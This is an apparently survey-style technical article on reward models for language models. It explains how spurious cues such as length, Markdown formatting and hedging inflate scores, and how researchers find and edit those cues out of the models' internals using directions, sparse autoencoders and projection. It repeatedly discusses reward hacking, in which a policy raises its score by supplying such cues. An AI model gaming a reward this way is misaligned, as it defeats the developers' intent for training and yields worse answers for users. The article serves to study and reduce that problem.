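# Removing Spurious Cues from Language-Model Reward Models by Editing Their Internals

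## Reward models and the cues they wrongly reward

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to select and train other language models, because training produces too many responses for people to grade. Many reward models also score a response higher because it is longer, has headings and bullet points, sounds confident or agrees with the user. Such a property is called a cue, and it is spurious when it changes the score without making the response better. A language model that trains on these scores can raise them by supplying spurious cues. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting higher scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of giving better responses.

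One remedy is to retrain the reward model. Several research groups have instead tried finding which of the model's internal activations represent the cue and changing them during scoring.

### From preference pairs to a score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three steps that were standard for turning a raw language model into an assistant around the time ChatGPT appeared. Developers first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between responses to roughly 100,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the assistant wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The model that writes the responses is called the policy. Newer recipes have many more stages, but the reward model's role has changed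 little.

The data for the second step are pairs. For a prompt $x$, an annotator (a person or another AI model) compares two responses and picks one, which gives a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the annotator picks $y_c$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

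Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise $-\log P$, averaged over all the pairs. Lambert notes that this loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, so a score has no meaning on its own.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an openly available reward model with eight billion parameters gave to three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and got 4.47. A third answer repeated the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.01 gap gives the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the first wrong answer. Against the longer wrong answer, the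 gap is −0.18 and the chance falls to 45.5%. If that pair were in the training data with the correct answer as the chosen one, its loss would be 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a tie, and training would push the correct answer's score up relative to the wrong one's.

The score comes out of the network at one narrow point. A language model processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers holds a vector of activations for every token, the hidden state. In an ordinary language model the last hidden state goes on to predict the next token. In a reward model it goes to a score head, usually one linear layer, which takes the final hidden state $h$ of the last token and returns

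$$r = w^\top h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ a constant. So whatever the network has registered about a response, its correctness as much as its length, affects the score only through this one vector. That is what makes the vector an attractive place to intervene.

### What happens to the scores afterwards

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert treats this as a sampling technique rather than training because it doesn't change the policy's weights. Applied to the three answers about the cat, it would return the long wrong one.

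Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift; it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase score. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

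$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential magnifies small flaws in a reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a $\beta$ of 0.05 in its reinforcement learning experiments. At that value, the long wrong answer's lead of 0.18 multiplies its odds relative to the correct answer by $e^{3.6}$, about 37. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor would be 1.4. Real training runs stop well short of the exact solution, but they move the model toward it.

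Doubling every score in the formula has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. An edit that shrinks or stretches a reward model's scores therefore changes training even if it preserves every ranking.

### Why preference data teach spurious cues

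Length is the best-studied spurious cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with thoroughness, and adds that the resulting preference for verbosity is a problem when people want a short, accurate answer. The training loss reflects only which answers annotators chose, not why, so if greater length helps predict their choices, giving it a positive weight lowers the loss.

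Training a policy against a reward model can turn annotators' mild preference for longer responses into a nearly absolute one. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model learns only a fixed bonus for the longer one. The bonus that minimises the loss is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If a policy is then trained against this reward model with $\beta = 0.05$, and the reference model writes two responses equally often, the exact solution favours the longer by $1.5^{20}$ to one, or roughly 3,300 to one.

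Preference datasets differ in how strongly they favor longer responses. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone hardly separates the two groups.

Preferring a longer response is sometimes correct. People often favour detailed answers because the detail is useful, and sometimes they ask for it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that this complicates its own attempt to remove the correlation between length and reward. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for long pieces of writing, has more short texts among its rejected responses than among its chosen ones. The paper declines to call this a bias because, in long-form writing, the fuller response often contains more useful information.

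The central difficulty in removing any cue is that it may also carry information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature of the text as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once all the other features are held fixed. Length will often not meet this definition, because it stands in for qualities such as completeness that nobody has measured separately. Preference data cannot settle whether length is spurious, since many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. A reward model that has lost all sensitivity to length may have lost part of its ability to recognise a complete answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that, with the correctness of the answer held fixed, extra words alone should not move the score enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one, which is a narrower aim than indifference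 to length.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

To edit a cue, one must first find it in a hidden state, which in a model of this size is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. One approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. A direction is a unit vector $p$, and the product $p^\top h$ measures how far a hidden state $h$ extends along it. If verbosity has a direction, then padding an answer without changing its content should move $h$ mostly along $p$. Fein and colleagues use the hypothesis as a practical first approximation, but some cues do not fit it.

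A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a finer division. It is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In its basic form an encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the result:

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

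ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix is the direction which that feature adds to the hidden state. The dictionary usually has many more features than the hidden state has entries, but only a few are active at a time. The training loss that Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, give for such networks brings this about:

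$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the layers that Sun and colleagues edited, between 34 and 50 features were active on average. Training does not assign meanings to features, so researchers infer them afterwards from the texts that activate each one. Some features may respond to Markdown, for example, and little else. The reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ can change a score even when no feature is switched off.

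### Editing inside, correcting outside, retraining

An internal edit changes a hidden state $h$ while the reward model processes a response, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. The edit may subtract the component of $h$ along a direction, or set chosen SAE features to zero and decode the rest.

External corrections adjust the reward model's score without changing the network. A typical example is the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, which gives a corrected score of $r - \lambda\, n_{\mathrm{tok}}/100$, where $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\lambda$ at 4, every extra hundred tokens lower the score by four points. Score calibration, a more flexible method, uses many scored responses to estimate how the score varies with length, then subtracts the estimated length component. Both methods take little compute and are easy to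 inspect, but they need a cue that software can measure in the text, which is simple for length and much harder for flattery. Fein and colleagues add that such corrections usually fit one relationship across all prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt, so a correction that works across prompts may not work within one. Another option is to retrain the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for instance, rebalances the training pairs by length and adds a length term to the reward model's loss. This requires preference data and a new training run. An internal edit needs neither, and it needs no formula linking the cue to the score. It does need access to the model's activations and a set of examples that isolate the cue (Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs), and it risks removing content that shares a direction with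 the cue.

### Two benchmarks

Most evaluations of these edits report preference accuracy, the share of fixed response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Two public benchmarks appear repeatedly in these evaluations.

RewardBench 2 serves mainly to measure how much performance a reward model loses when it is edited. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Five of the six domains cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following exact instructions ("Answer without the letter u") and focus, meaning whether a response addresses the question at all. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores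 every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. When Malik and colleagues published their results, the best model scored 84.1.

RM-Bench directly tests whether style affects a reward model's judgments. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most cases, so the correct one does not also come from a better writer. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall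 into three splits.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed, plain | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy setting, the better response also has the more attractive style. In Normal, the styles match. In Hard, the worse response has the more attractive style, so a reward model that responds to style tends to favour the wrong answer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-ranked model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

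A rise in Hard accuracy after an edit has to be read alongside Easy accuracy. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on both. One that penalised elaborate style would score higher on Hard than on Easy, as did SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, further down the same ranking, with 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy. An edit that overcorrects for style could produce the same pattern and look like a success if only Hard accuracy were checked.

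The styles also differ in more than formatting. GPT-4o was told to produce the plain-text version by removing the Markdown and leaving the content unchanged, but in the safety domain the average chosen response fell from 385 tokens to 172. Removing markup is unlikely to account for so large a drop, so the effect of Markdown in this domain is partly confounded with the effect of length.

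## Locating a cue inside the reward model

To edit a cue out of a reward model, researchers must first choose which direction or SAE features to change. Most compare the model's activations on texts with and without the cue. They often don't use the reward score in this search, so they can find a direction or feature that represents the cue but has little effect on the score.

### Paired responses and the difference of means

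The simplest target is a single direction. Fein and colleagues compute one from paired responses, which share their content and differ in one cue. They run the reward model on every response, collect the hidden states $h_i^+$ of the responses with the cue and $h_j^-$ of those without it, and subtract one average from the other:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}, \qquad \bar h^+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+, \quad \bar h^- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-$$

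Dividing by the length of the difference makes $p$ a unit vector. Suppose hidden states had only two entries. If two padded answers gave (3, 1) and (2, 5), and their concise versions gave (1, 1) and (0, 5), the averages would be (2.5, 3) and (0.5, 3). Their difference would be (2, 0), so $p$ would be (1, 0). The second entry cancels out because it varies with the question but not with the padding. Anything that differs in the same way in every pair remains in $p$.

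The pairs follow fixed templates.

| Cue | With the cue (+) | Without it (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct solution, rewritten to be two to three times longer | The original correct solution |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" | "The answer is…" |
| Position, multiple choice | The chosen answer is at a given position, A to D | The chosen answer is at another position |
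| Position, free text | The question lists the correct answer first | The question lists the correct answer last |

The length pairs come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A small language model solved the problems, and Fein and colleagues had it expand its correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. For hedging and position, they took 500 questions from each of three question sets and 1,172 from a fourth. The multiple-choice template yields a direction for each of the four positions, and they adjust these directions to be perpendicular to one another. In the free-text template, the response stays the same and only the order of options in the question changes.

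To check that the final hidden state contains this information, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two sides of each contrast. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five reward models, the AUC was 0.84 to 1.00 for length, 0.81 to 1.00 for hedging and 0.64 to 0.94 for position.

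### Searching a dictionary of features

Finding a cue with a sparse autoencoder means picking a few features from a very long list. For SteerRM, Sun and colleagues search ten layers with 131,072 features each, or about 1.3 million candidates. Their cue is Markdown formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 1,000 answers in Markdown and made a copy of each with the markup removed. After filtering out near-duplicate questions and copies with leftover markup, Sun and colleagues kept 125 pairs each for code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.

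For each response they average a feature's activation over all tokens except special ones, such as the markers for the start and end of a text. Subtracting the plain version's average from the Markdown version's gives a difference $d_{i,j}$ for pair $i$ and feature $j$. The mean of these differences over the 500 pairs measures strength, and their variance measures instability. Sun and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1 across all the layers, which gives $\tilde\mu_j$ and $\tilde v_j$, and combine them:

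$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde v_j + \epsilon}$$

A feature with a rescaled mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 scores about 2. A feature with a weaker but steadier response, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05, scores about 8. The method discards features whose original mean difference is not positive and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also affects the ranking. A feature that is almost never active has a variance near zero, but its rescaled mean can be well above zero because the features that Markdown suppresses are at the bottom of the scale. If $\epsilon$ were tiny, these rarely active features would outrank the ones that respond strongly to formatting.

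The selection depends on having enough pairs. Of the ten features selected from 50 pairs, only three matched those selected from the default 500. Six matched with 100 pairs, and nine with 1,000. Switching off the features selected from 100 pairs raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for those from 500, although Sun and colleagues call the results comparable. The source of the pairs mattered less, as 500 pairs taken from RM-Bench itself gave seven of the same ten features.

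Paired responses require researchers to name the cue in advance. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, start instead from the reward model's mistakes. They study process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than the whole response. In one of their examples a step requires $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, and receives 0.973. They label steps that are wrong but highly scored as reward hacking, and put all other steps in a second group. For each feature they then divide the gap between the two groups' average activations by the standard error of that gap, which gives a t-statistic:

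$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j - \bar b_j}{\mathrm{SE}_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_j^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_j)}{n_a} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b_j)}{n_b}$$

Here $a_j$ denotes the feature's activations on the reward-hacking steps and $b_j$ its activations on all other steps. Bars denote means, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of steps in the two groups. A feature qualifies if $t_j$ is above 4 or below −4 and its mean activation is above zero in at least one group.

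That threshold excludes most chance findings but not weak effects. With 10,000 steps in each group, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would pass. The comparison group also mixes correct steps with high and low scores and wrong steps with low scores. A feature can therefore qualify because it tracks high scores in general, or errors in general, without causing any error to score highly. Comparing wrong steps that scored highly with wrong steps that scored poorly would separate these possibilities better.

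*SAFER* (2025) finds the features whose activations differ most between the chosen and rejected responses in preference data. It then asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each feature is to safety and keeps only those with the top rating of 5. Unlike a t-test, the rating step considers what a feature means, but it relies on GPT-4o's interpretation of that feature.

### Ranking features by their effect on the score

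Ablation tests a feature's influence directly. Researchers set the feature to zero, let the network carry on, and record how far the score moves. If $h$ is the hidden state at some layer, $z_j$ the feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction, the effect is

$$\Delta_j = r(h) - r(h - z_j d_j) \approx z_j\, d_j^\top \nabla_h r$$

where $r(h)$ is the score that the rest of the network produces from $h$. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the feature was raising the score. An exact test takes an extra run through the network for every feature, so researchers can first use the approximation on the right, known as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all features from one gradient. They then ablate the most promising few hundred individually. Even an exact test can miss a cue that the dictionary has split among several features, because removing one of them leaves the others in place.

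At the final hidden state, the gradient is the score head's weight vector $w$, so a feature's contribution is $z_j\,(w^\top d_j)$. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the product $w^\top d_j$ to rank features without running the network. *IR$^3$* (2026) trains the autoencoder with an extra penalty on reconstruction errors along $w$, so that the dictionary preserves the part of the hidden state that determines the score.

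In earlier work, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues examined small Pythia language models that had been trained on a reward, rather than reward models themselves. They picked the layers whose weights had changed most during that training and fitted two autoencoders of different sizes to each. They kept the features that appeared in both autoencoders and had GPT-4 describe them. In a model trained to write positive film reviews, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, but so did 13 of 50 in the model without this training. The researchers suspected that the descriptions were skewed because their sample contained only film reviews.

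*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) adds an ablation test in which the reward came from a fixed list of words with sentiment values. Switching off the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant lowered the average reward of 1,000 completions from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another. In a third model, the average stayed at 1.43. GPT-4 therefore identified features that affected behaviour in two of the three models. However, these features show what a policy learned from a reward, which may differ from what a reward model responds to.

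| Method | Comparison | Result | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (Fein and colleagues) | Paired responses | One direction per cue, four for multiple-choice position | None |
| Strength and stability (Sun and colleagues) | 500 Markdown and plain-text pairs | Ten features | None |
| t-test (Song and colleagues) | Wrong, highly scored steps and all other steps | Every feature that passes the threshold | Helps define the groups |
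| Rated differences (*SAFER*) | Chosen and rejected responses | Features that GPT-4o rates 5 | None |
| Ablation | The same text with and without a feature | A ranking by change in score | Decides the ranking |

### Which layer and which token

Fein and colleagues use the final layer's hidden state $h$ at the last token of the response, which is the input to the score head. Moving $h$ by one unit along a direction $p$ found there therefore changes the score by a known amount, $w^\top p$. The drawback is that by this point the network has combined the cue with its assessment of the content.

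Sun and colleagues work near the other end of the network, partly because of the SAEs available to them. They use Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model rather than a reward model. To find out which layers these SAEs still fit, they ran real user queries through a reward model, replaced each layer's hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured the damage.

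In layers 0 to 9, the mean squared reconstruction error ranged from 0.00006 to 0.004 and the score changed by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Beyond layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude and the change in score became erratic. Sun and colleagues infer that the early layers still represent text much as the base model does, whereas reward training has altered the later ones. Their dictionaries for each layer's feed-forward output were less stable than those for the full hidden state.

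A shift of around one point with no feature switched off could reverse the order of close pairs. Most pairs would probably keep their order, since Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points between preferred and rejected responses on a later version of the same reward model. Reconstruction may also shift both scores in the same direction, which would make reversals less likely.

Within layers 0 to 9, most of the 100 features that respond best to formatting are in layers 1 to 3. This is plausible, because a pair of asterisks takes little processing to detect. Sun and colleagues did not search layers 10 to 31, where their dictionaries fit badly, so later layers may also contain formatting features. Nadaf projected the hidden state onto $w$ after each layer and found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.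 This suggests that the later layers matter for the score. An edit in layers 1 to 3 therefore removes formatting information well before the model has turned it into a preference.

Song and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training SAEs on the process reward models themselves, one per layer, using 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. The resulting dictionaries are not very sparse. In the layer for which they report training curves, the average number of active features fell only from about 4,100 to 3,600 during training, compared with a few dozen in Sun and colleagues' dictionaries. With thousands of features active at once, each one is less likely to stand for a single recognisable property of the text.

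The choice of token also matters. The last token's activations can draw on the whole response, which suits a cue like length. Markdown appears only at particular tokens, so Sun and colleagues average activations over all tokens. This dilutes rare markup. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 on five tokens of a 500-token answer, and zero elsewhere, averages only 0.1.

### Pairs that differ in more than the cue

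The difference of means captures everything that consistently separates the two sides of a pair, including differences the researcher did not intend. Fein and colleagues produced the longer solutions by requesting more explanation, more detail at each step and additional context, so their length direction may also represent thoroughness. Their hedged answers all begin with the same seven extra words, so the hedging direction could partly represent that phrase.

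Accidental differences vary from one pair to the next, so they average out over a large and varied set of examples. A difference that the template introduces remains, and more pairs only make the estimate of it more precise. Marks and colleagues argue that a large and varied set leaves only the property that the researchers meant to contrast, but this holds only if the template introduces no other difference.

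Stripping Markdown from a finished answer gives more closely matched pairs than rewriting it, and Sun and colleagues found no loss of information when they checked 50 pairs by hand. But in the example they publish, about planning a birthday party, the plain version omits the words "Planning Tips", which appear as a heading in the Markdown answer. Some of the features they select also seem to be tied to content. One that responds to Markdown headings and code blocks was automatically described as "terms related to software installation and usage instructions". Such instructions are full of headings and code, so switching the feature off could remove information about the subject along with the formatting.

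A direction extracted from contrasting texts may also capture properties other than the intended concept. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts this way and added each one to the hidden states of a Skywork reward model. Each unit of the "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77, and each unit of the "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so directions that captured only those concepts should point roughly opposite ways and move the score in opposite directions. Both probably contain some other property that the reward model scores highly. The "verbosity" direction also raised the score, by 0.91 per unit, although the same model tended to score the longer version lower in a test with actual text. That test had only three pairs, so the contradiction is suggestive at most.

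Fein and colleagues found that the choice of examples affects how well the method works, so they built a separate length direction for open-ended questions. They sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. These examples resemble the responses that the reward model will compare, but their content also varies, and a longer response may well be longer because it is more complete.

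### Features that track a label without moving the score

A feature can differ sharply between two groups of responses and still have no influence on the score. Nadaf tested a related assumption, that the parts of a network that contribute most to the score are also the parts the score depends on. Each layer of a reward model adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from its attention block and one from its feed-forward block. Multiplying each vector by $w$ splits the final score into contributions from 64 components. Nadaf compared these contributions with the results of activation patching. This method replaces a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in score.

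The two measures ranked the components differently. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in a second model, ArmoRM. For one pair that tested helpfulness, the largest contributions in the Skywork model came from the last three feed-forward blocks, but patching these blocks had almost no effect. Patching the first two layers had the largest effects. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late block but not for a missing early one.

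This experiment used only one pair of responses for each of three quality dimensions. Large effects in the first layers are also unsurprising, because replacing their output amounts to replacing much of the text. But the result shows that $w^\top d_j$, or any other measure of contribution, needs to be confirmed by an intervention. Song and colleagues intervened by changing the features that their t-test had selected. This lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected other steps, while changing randomly chosen features did almost nothing. The t-test therefore selected features that influence the score, though the effect is small compared with a score like 0.973.

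Intervening on the selected features does not show what they represent. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how easily comparing high-reward and low-reward text can mislead in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs, with average rewards of 2.83 and 0.06. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the layer-22 activations of Llama-3.1-8B on these texts, and looked for features that distinguished good reasoning from bad.

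At first the researchers seemed to have found some separation between the two groups. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters, was 0.005 using all the features. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and mapped them into a low-dimensional space.

Nagilla and colleagues then checked whether simpler properties of the text could explain the difference. A classifier that used only words and short phrases reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Another used only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether its final answer was in a box. It reached 0.70, with a wide margin of ±0.20, and length alone reached 0.60. The median high-reward solution had 1,211 words, and the median low-reward one had 453. Among high-reward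 solutions, 99% had a boxed answer and all had a closed reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning quality was therefore a difference in whether the model had finished its answer.

Nagilla and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a Llama Scope dictionary, which had not been trained on these solutions. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and even the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. Much of the original score of 0.79 therefore came from using the same 2,000 texts to train the SAE, select the features and measure the separation. They did not train an SAE on similar solutions without filtering them by reward, so they cannot tell how much the filtering contributed. Their results also come from single runs on an ordinary language model rather than a reward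 model.

The same confound could affect any search that sorts text by reward or preference, including the t-test on reasoning steps and the comparison of chosen with rejected responses. Such a search may flag a feature as spurious when the reward model needs it to recognise a finished answer.

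## Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

Once researchers have a direction for a cue, they can subtract it from the hidden state just before the score head computes the score. Fein and colleagues applied this edit to five reward models and four cues: length, hedging, an answer's position in a list, and stated confidence. When the score head is linear, the edit amounts to a simple penalty, and the algebra of that penalty explains much of what they found.

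### The projection formula

The reading of a direction $p$ on a hidden state $h$ is the product $p^\top h$. Null-space projection subtracts the matching component:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Because $p$ has length one, the edited state's reading is $(1-\alpha)$ times the original. At $\alpha = 1$ the reading is zero, so $h'$ lies in the null space of $p^\top$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the reading is half the original, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ it is half the original size with the opposite sign. Fein and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ as the standard setting and vary it only for stated confidence.

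The direction appears twice in the formula, so replacing $p$ with $-p$ changes nothing. Removing a "hedging" direction is the same edit as removing the opposite, "confidence" direction.

Removing several directions takes one more step, because directions that overlap share a component, and subtracting each in turn from the original state would subtract the shared part twice. Take $p_1 = (1, 0)$, $p_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 0)$. The readings are 1 and 0.6, and subtracting both components leaves $(-0.36, -0.48)$. These two directions span the whole plane, so removing them should have left $(0, 0)$. The Gram-Schmidt procedure avoids this by making the directions perpendicular first. It keeps $p_1$ as $u_1$, subtracts from $p_2$ its component along $u_1$, and rescales the remainder to length one, which here gives $u_2 = (0, 1)$. The edit for any number of directions is then

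$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_i (u_i^\top h)\,u_i$$

Fein and colleagues use this form for the four answer positions in multiple-choice questions.

### The edit as a penalty on the score

Putting the edited state into a linear score head, $r = w^\top h + b$, gives

$$r' = w^\top h' + b = r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,(p^\top h)$$

The factor $w^\top p$ is the same for every response, and only the reading $p^\top h$ varies. The edit therefore penalises the reading, just as a length penalty penalises the number of tokens. The score head determines the coefficient, whereas in an external correction the developer chooses it or, as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), estimates it from scored responses. If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of the reading, the full-strength edit subtracts 0.5 per unit. If the head already penalises the cue, $w^\top p$ is negative and the edit adds points back. If $w$ and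 $p$ are perpendicular, the edit leaves the score unchanged, even if the hidden state clearly encodes the cue.

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the gap between their scores becomes

$$r'_A - r'_B = (r_A - r_B) - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,\big(p^\top h_A - p^\top h_B\big)$$

If two responses have the same reading, the difference between their scores doesn't change. A pair's order reverses only if the penalty on the higher-scoring response exceeds the penalty on the other by more than the original difference in scores.

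Replacing the head's weights with $w' = w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p$ and leaving the hidden state alone gives the same scores. Editing activations at this layer is therefore equivalent to changing one weight vector once, and it leaves everything the network computes before the head unchanged. If a cue has already distorted the network's assessment of whether an answer is correct, removing the cue's direction from the final hidden state will not undo the distortion.

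### Which of the tested models have a linear head

The penalty formula requires a linear score head, which Lambert describes as the most common design. *LLaMA*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used software library, describes the same design for models built on Llama. Two of the five tested models, Skywork-Llama-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's AllenAI-Llama-8B, load through that library's standard class.

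The other two recent models, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, come from the same series as Skywork-Llama-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists all three as Bradley-Terry reward models, so their heads are very probably linear too. Their average scores over seven benchmarks differ widely, at 70.9 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 79.3 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 85.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The penalty formula is exact for these four models, provided the edit comes after the network's last normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state.

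The fifth model is an exception. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, from 2023, builds on DeBERTa, an older kind of network that classifies text and does not generate it. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_deberta* (2020) shows that its classifier starts from the first token's hidden state and passes it through a layer of weights and an activation function. A later version of the code, Hugging Face's *modelling deberta v2*, copies this component. The score therefore has the form

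$$r = v^\top \phi(W h_1 + c) + b$$

where $h_1$ is the first token's hidden state, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $W$, $c$, $v$ and $b$ are learned.

Editing the last token's state in DeBERTa's final layer would leave the score unchanged, because the head does not use that token. The edit did change DeBERTa's scores, so Fein and colleagues must have applied it either to $h_1$ or to the output of $\phi$. The formula is exact for the output of $\phi$, since only a linear layer follows. For $h_1$ it is an approximation whose coefficient varies between responses, which may make DeBERTa's results less regular.

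### A two-axis example

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, quality and length, and the score head had weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ and no constant. Response A is good and fairly long, at (3, 4). Response B is worse and short, at (2, 1). Response C is as good as B but heavily padded, at (2, 7). The original scores are 5, 2.5 and 5.5, so C's padding makes it score higher than A, even though A is better.

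| | Original | Remove (0, 1) | Remove (0.6, 0.8) | Remove (0.6, 0.8) at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weights | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| A (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C (2, 7) | 5.5 | 2 | −1.3 | 2.1 |

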